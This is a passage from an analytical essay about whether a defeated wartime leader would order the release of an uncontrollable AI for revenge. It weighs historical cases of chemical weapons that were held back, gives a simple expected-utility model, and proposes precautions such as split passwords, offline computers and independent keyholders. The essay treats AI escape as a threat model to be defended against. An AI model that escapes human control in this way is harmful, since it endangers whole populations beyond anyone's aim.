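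Disobedience would also take a different form. A German engineer could destroy only half of a bridge, but an order to release an uncontrollable AI can't be partly carried out. An engineer could, however, run a harmless program, show the leader convincing activity on a screen and tell him the AI had been released. The leader might have no way to check and would probably not have time. Faking the demolition of a power station was much harder once an inspector arrived.

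The preparations could involve more people than the final command. Somebody would have to obtain and pay for computers abroad, move very large files to them and make sure the system could run without help. If this work began months before the defeat, the people doing it would have time to object, delay or warn the enemy, but by the last week the enemy might already have cut the country's internet cables. To be able to release the system in an hour with one assistant, a leader would need to have prepared well before he knew he was going to lose.

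### An uncertain instrument of revenge

Several leaders facing defeat held back chemical or biological weapons. Hitler did not use his nerve agents, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical and biological warheads in 1991. Japan had used plague and other diseases as weapons in China, but did not use them against the advancing Americans. According to a later account, General Umezu, who resisted surrender in August 1945, had stopped a plan that March to attack the United States with them. He reportedly feared that the attack would turn a war between two countries into an endless battle between humanity and bacteria.

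Umezu's reported objection is unusually relevant because he was worried about a weapon that would spread beyond anyone's control. But Japan's leaders still hoped for acceptable terms in March 1945, and Saddam expected to remain in power in 1991. Of the three, only Hitler clearly had such a weapon while facing the certain loss of everything, and nobody knows why he didn't use it. The cases are some evidence that leaders hesitate to use such weapons even when desperate, but there are too few to support a percentage.

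Revenge is also aimed at a particular victim, and an uncontrollable AI might harm someone else instead. Torres argues that people with different motives would pick different weapons. A negative utilitarian would want something likely to kill everybody at once. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted industrial civilisation to collapse, would have had less use for such a weapon because he did not want humans to die out. A leader who hates one country would probably prefer a missile he can aim at it. He would turn to an uncontrollable AI mainly if he had no missiles left or they could not reach the enemy.

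The preference model can include the possibility that the system strikes a deal with the victor. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of ruining both nations and a 30% chance of making the enemy 50% better off, and otherwise changes nothing. The leader's expected loss from harm to his own nation is 0.2a, while his expected gain from the effects on the enemy is only 0.2h − 0.15h, or 0.05h. With no hope of rescue and no offer of exile, he would favor release only if h were more than four times a. If the system could only do harm, h would only have to exceed a. A leader who thought this through would often conclude that the release might help his enemy.

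A defeated leader might release the AI without thinking through the consequences. In a rage, he may care more about doing something enormous than about who suffers, and he could die believing he had succeeded. A leader who wants later generations to admire him has more reason for caution, since the system could kill everyone who would remember him. He might still release it if his scientists had told him it would stop at the border.

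### What would change the estimate

A government could make a revenge release less likely by preventing its leader from ordering one alone. It might divide the passwords between several officials, keep the computers off outside networks, and appoint at least one keyholder whom the leader cannot dismiss. It has to take these precautions before the war goes badly, because a ruler who expects to lose will replace awkward officials with loyal ones. The precautions also fail if anyone involved keeps a private copy of the AI. An outsider can therefore judge the danger better from the number of people who could release the system alone than from the number who normally take part.

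A victor can make a leader less likely to release an uncontrollable AI by offering him a refuge, and his people a peace they could live with. These offers should come early in the defeat, while he still has time to test whether they are sincere. Demands for unconditional surrender, threats of execution and talk of destroying the nation make release more likely, although a victor may have good reasons for refusing to let a murderous ruler go free. Offers to the engineers and guards could matter even more, because the technician who has to start the system probably wants to go home, even if a fanatical leader may reject any future the victor offers him.
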